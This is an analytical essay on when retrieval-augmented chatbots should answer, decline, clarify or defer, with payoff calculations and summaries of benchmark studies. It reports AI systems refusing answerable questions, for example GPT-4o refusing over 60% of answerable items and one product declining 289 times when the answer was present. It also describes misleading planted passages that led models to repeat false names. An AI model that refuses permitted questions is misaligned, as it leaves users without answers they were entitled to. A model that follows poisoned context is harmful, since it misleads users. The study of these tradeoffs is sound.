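The film chatbot should answer almost anything. For the medical chatbot, a small gain in accuracy makes a large difference. At 95% accuracy, it should answer only when it is nearly certain that its answer will be relevant, while at 99%, a 50% chance of relevance is enough.

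The penalty for declining matters as much as the penalty for errors. If the penalty for declining is 0.5 in the first example instead of 0.1, the relevance threshold at 95% truth falls from 0.37 to 0.06. If it is 1 in the medical example, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.17. Someone who asks what to do after taking too much of a drug could be worse off with a refusal than with a slightly unreliable answer, although directing them to emergency services would be better than either. If an operator sets the penalty for declining near zero because refusals never produce complaints about false advice, the system will refuse too often.

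Under the first set of payoffs, the small classifier in the health study may have blocked questions worth answering. People rated the replies to the 48 4chan messages it caught at a mean relevance of 4.04 out of 5, so at least 52% of the ratings must have been 4 or 5. If such a rating means that the reply was relevant, and 95% of the replies were true whether or not they were relevant, answering was better than declining on average. The LLM judge's mean of 3.54 guarantees only 27%, so its scores don't show whether answering was better.

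### Responses between answering and refusing

A system that can't fully answer a question has options besides giving a wrong answer or refusing outright. The table gives examples for the vaccine chatbot.

| Response | What the chatbot might write | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | "Adults with chronic illnesses can get the vaccine. My documents don't mention fibromyalgia." | The user takes it as a complete answer |
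| Statement of coverage | "I couldn't find how long flu is contagious. My documents cover COVID-19 vaccines, including getting one at the same visit as a flu shot." | The user still has no answer |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the flu vaccine or the COVID-19 vaccine?" | Delay, if the documents can't help either way |
| Labelled general knowledge | "This isn't from my documents, but most adults with flu can infect others for up to about a week." | It may be false, and the user has no source to check |
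| Redirection | "The public health agency's flu page should cover this." | The page may not have the answer |
| Referral to a person | "I've sent your question to a nurse, who will reply today." | Staff time and delay |

The statement of coverage contains the same fact as the original flu reply, but it is better because it follows a warning to the user not to read that fact as an answer.

A partial answer needs passages that narrow down the possibilities, which the ones about flu shots don't.

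A clarifying question helps only if the user's reply could change what the system does. Asking wouldn't help with flu's contagious period, for example, because the documents don't contain it. But suppose someone asks "Can I get the shot this week?" and is equally likely to mean either of two vaccines, while the documents can answer only for the COVID-19 vaccine. Answering about that one immediately has about a 0.475 chance of being relevant, which is worth 0.03 under the first payoffs. If the chatbot asks first, half the time it can give an answer that is 95% likely to be relevant, worth 0.64, and half the time it declines, worth −0.1, for an average of 0.27. Even after subtracting 0.1 for the user's time, asking first is worth 0.17, compared with 0.03 for answering immediately.

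Whether a system should offer general knowledge depends partly on its model. In Kim and colleagues' medical data, 96.4% of the statements GPT-4o attributed to sources it supplied itself were true, compared with 85.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a reply contains one statement that is certain to be relevant, its expected payoff under the first payoffs is 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama, so both should answer. Under the medical payoffs, the values are 0.24 and −2.15, so only GPT-4o should. A label such as "this isn't from my documents" could reduce the harm from false statements if it leads people to check, but an operator who has promised to use only approved documents can't offer general knowledge even with a label.

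### When deferring beats declining

Deferring a question to a person makes sense if that person is likely to know the answer and the user can wait for it. Let $h$ be the chance that the person gives a good answer, worth 1, and let $k$ be the cost of staff time and delay. If the person can't help, the user is in the same position as after a refusal. Deferring is then worth

$$h - 0.1(1-h) - k$$

Deferring is better than declining when $1.1h > k$. With $h = 0.8$ and $k = 0.5$, deferring is worth 0.28. A system that can defer should then answer only if its own answer is worth more than 0.28, which at 95% truth means a chance of relevance above 0.67. The threshold was 0.37 with no one to defer to, so the best threshold for a gate depends on who is available to take the deferred questions.

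Declining is better than deferring if the staff know no more than the documents. It is also better for questions that policy forbids anyone to answer, such as a request for the name of a Protein Data Bank employee, and probably for most of the 4chan messages. The value of $k$ isn't fixed, because each deferred question makes the next user wait longer. An operator whose staff can handle 50 questions a day should send them the 50 that would benefit most from deferral compared with the best alternative. These won't always be the least relevant questions, because a hostile remark may score low on relevance and gain nothing from a person's attention.

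### How early models traded one error for another

A system can follow a rule like this only if it can tell good evidence from bad. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, an early test of this skill in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions from the openings of Wikipedia articles and judged up to ten retrieved passages per question. For some questions, none of the passages had the answer. One was what the AC button on a calculator stands for, and the search returned Wikipedia's article on calculators, which didn't explain it.

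The models only had to report whether an answer was present, so the test doesn't measure how well they write answers. Llama 2 and Orca 2 reported an answer in over 88% of the cases where there was none. Mixtral 8x7B did so in only 17.4%, but it missed more than 40% of the answers that were there. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two errors, reporting an answer in 35.5% of the cases where there was none.

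Thakur and colleagues also tried four prompts on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column adds the two error rates.

| Prompt | Claimed an answer that wasn't there | Missed an answer that was there | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% | 65.5 |
| Casts the model as an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% | 67.9 |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% | 66.2 |
| Asks for an explanation first | 30.3% | 33.8% | 64.1 |

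Rewording the prompt made the model more or less willing to claim an answer, but barely improved its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Training on similar examples didn't help either. Mistral-7B got worse on both measures, while Llama 3 8B missed fewer answers but made more false claims.

### What kind of question a system can't answer

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, generate six kinds of unanswerable request for any knowledge base. (They are a different group from Peng and colleagues, who made ELOQ.) An LLM judge decides whether each response is acceptable, using criteria specific to the kind of request. For example, if someone asks "Is a pet allowed?" without naming a place, the system may refuse, ask for the missing detail or give an answer that covers several possibilities. The judge agreed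 with human labels about 84% of the time, so small differences in the scores mean little.

Requests with missing details were the hardest. On the TriviaQA dataset, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 17% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30%. For requests whose answers weren't in the knowledge base, the rates were 81% and 95%. Those requests may have been unusually easy, because the researchers made them from recent news that the knowledge base was unlikely to contain. The flu question is harder because the passages about flu shots are related to it but don't contain the answer.

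The choice of prompt made a large difference, and here the tradeoff between errors was not fixed. For each prompt, the table gives the share of ordinary questions the system answered correctly and the share of unanswerable requests it handled acceptably. The prompts are ordered by how rarely the system answered ordinary questions.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
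|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| More restrictive | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Most restrictive | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

On TriviaQA, whose questions are fairly simple, the middle prompt greatly improved the handling of unanswerable requests without reducing correct answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, it reduced correct answers by five per 100 ordinary questions. The most restrictive prompt was a worse choice than the middle one on both datasets. On MuSiQue, it produced about two more acceptable responses per 100 unanswerable requests but lost 28 correct answers per 100 ordinary questions.

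Newer models don't necessarily do better on such requests. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) reports acceptable response rates of 67% for GPT-4o, 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5 on requests made with the method of Peng, Choubey and colleagues. All three did worse on the harder requests the study introduced.

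*RefusalBench* tests whether models can identify why they should refuse. It starts with questions that leading models of 2024 and 2025 all answered well, then alters the question or its passages in one of 176 ways, such as by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. Mildly altered questions can still be answered, so the test can detect both refusals of answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model gives the right reason.

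Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. A single score can be misleading. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all had mild damage, so GPT-4o would presumably refuse fewer ordinary ones.

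The reason for a refusal affects what a system should do next. It can correct a false premise, ask the user about an ambiguity or search again for a missing fact. A model that detects only that something is wrong can't choose between these responses.

*RefusalBench* also asked models how confident they were. They gave the highest available confidence for more than 73% of responses, although only 40–69% were right. Developers using any rule based on probabilities therefore need to adjust such estimates against a sample of graded answers before putting them into the formula for $V$. If most answers share the same stated confidence, however, adjusting the estimates can't show which answers are wrong.

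### Results from August 2026

Refusal rates differ so much across three studies from August 2026 that test design must matter a lot. *EnterpriseRAG* uses requests from real business systems, with long instructions about format, role and handling of evidence. On 227 requests whose passages lacked the answer, refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Reasoning versions of models did better than ordinary ones, by 18.1 percentage points for Qwen3-235B.

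Only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often when the request included instructions on handling missing evidence. The researchers compared requests that happened to include such instructions with others that didn't, so other differences between the requests could have hidden a benefit.

The paper says the Qwen model hallucinated in the other 93.4% of cases. The refusal check can't establish this, because true but irrelevant replies also fail it. Some of these failures may be more like the flu reply than a false claim, and those would do a user much less harm.

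Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found nearly the opposite. When a prompt told three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered 1% or fewer of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. The difference is more likely due to the tasks than to small models being much better judges than Claude Opus 4.5. Setiawan's questions each had a short factual answer, and the output format forced the model to choose between "answer" and "abstain", whereas the business requests called for long replies under many instructions at once. This suggests that having the model decide whether to answer in a separate step, before it writes anything, would be an easy improvement.

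The same models failed badly when the passages were wrong. Setiawan edited passages to support a false answer, such as by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's. With the same instruction to abstain, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The passages met Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so a sufficiency check would have passed them, and a relevance check would have passed the answers.

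Guarding against such errors meant losing many correct answers. The instruction to abstain had already reduced the share of questions answered with good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers were correct. A stricter policy also had the model answer from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of questions answered with misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers the model had given from good passages. Using a separate model to check the passages against the remembered answer had almost the same benefit and discarded 31% of those correct answers. Either policy would be hard to justify for a health department with carefully reviewed documents, since misleading passages should be rare there and nearly all of the lost answers would be to ordinary questions.

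Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, as the paper discloses. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and asked each product every question three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out to lack the answer, so each product had 54 chances to give an unsupported answer.

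| Product and model | Declined (all questions) | Answered without support | Right answers among those | Right when it answered (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 6 | 98.0% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 33 | 97.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 6 | 97.5% |

The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but Google's almost never declined. The test's 18 unsupported questions are enough to distinguish Google's product from the other two, but too few to rank those two. OpenAI's and Google's products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer. CustomGPT.ai's wasn't, because its platform takes instructions in another form. Google's model also came from its cheaper, faster line.

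The scoring affects the comparison too. Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, took away 4 for a wrong one, and treated any answer without support as wrong even if it was true. This last rule turned 33 of Google's right answers into errors, but only six of CustomGPT.ai's. Without it, Google's product would have led CustomGPT.ai's by about 0.07 points per question instead of 0.03. The rule is reasonable for a buyer who wants answers only from the documents, but it happens to favour the authors' own product, CustomGPT.ai, over Google's. OpenAI's product came first either way, and the researchers released their logs so others can check the scores.

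CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times (11.1%) when the documents did contain the answer, and these failures deserve as much attention as Google's 53 unsupported answers. In 89% of those cases its search had returned no sources, so better search would help its users more than a model that declines less often. In earlier trial runs, though, a third of the product's failures came after the search had found the answer, and improving the search won't fix those.
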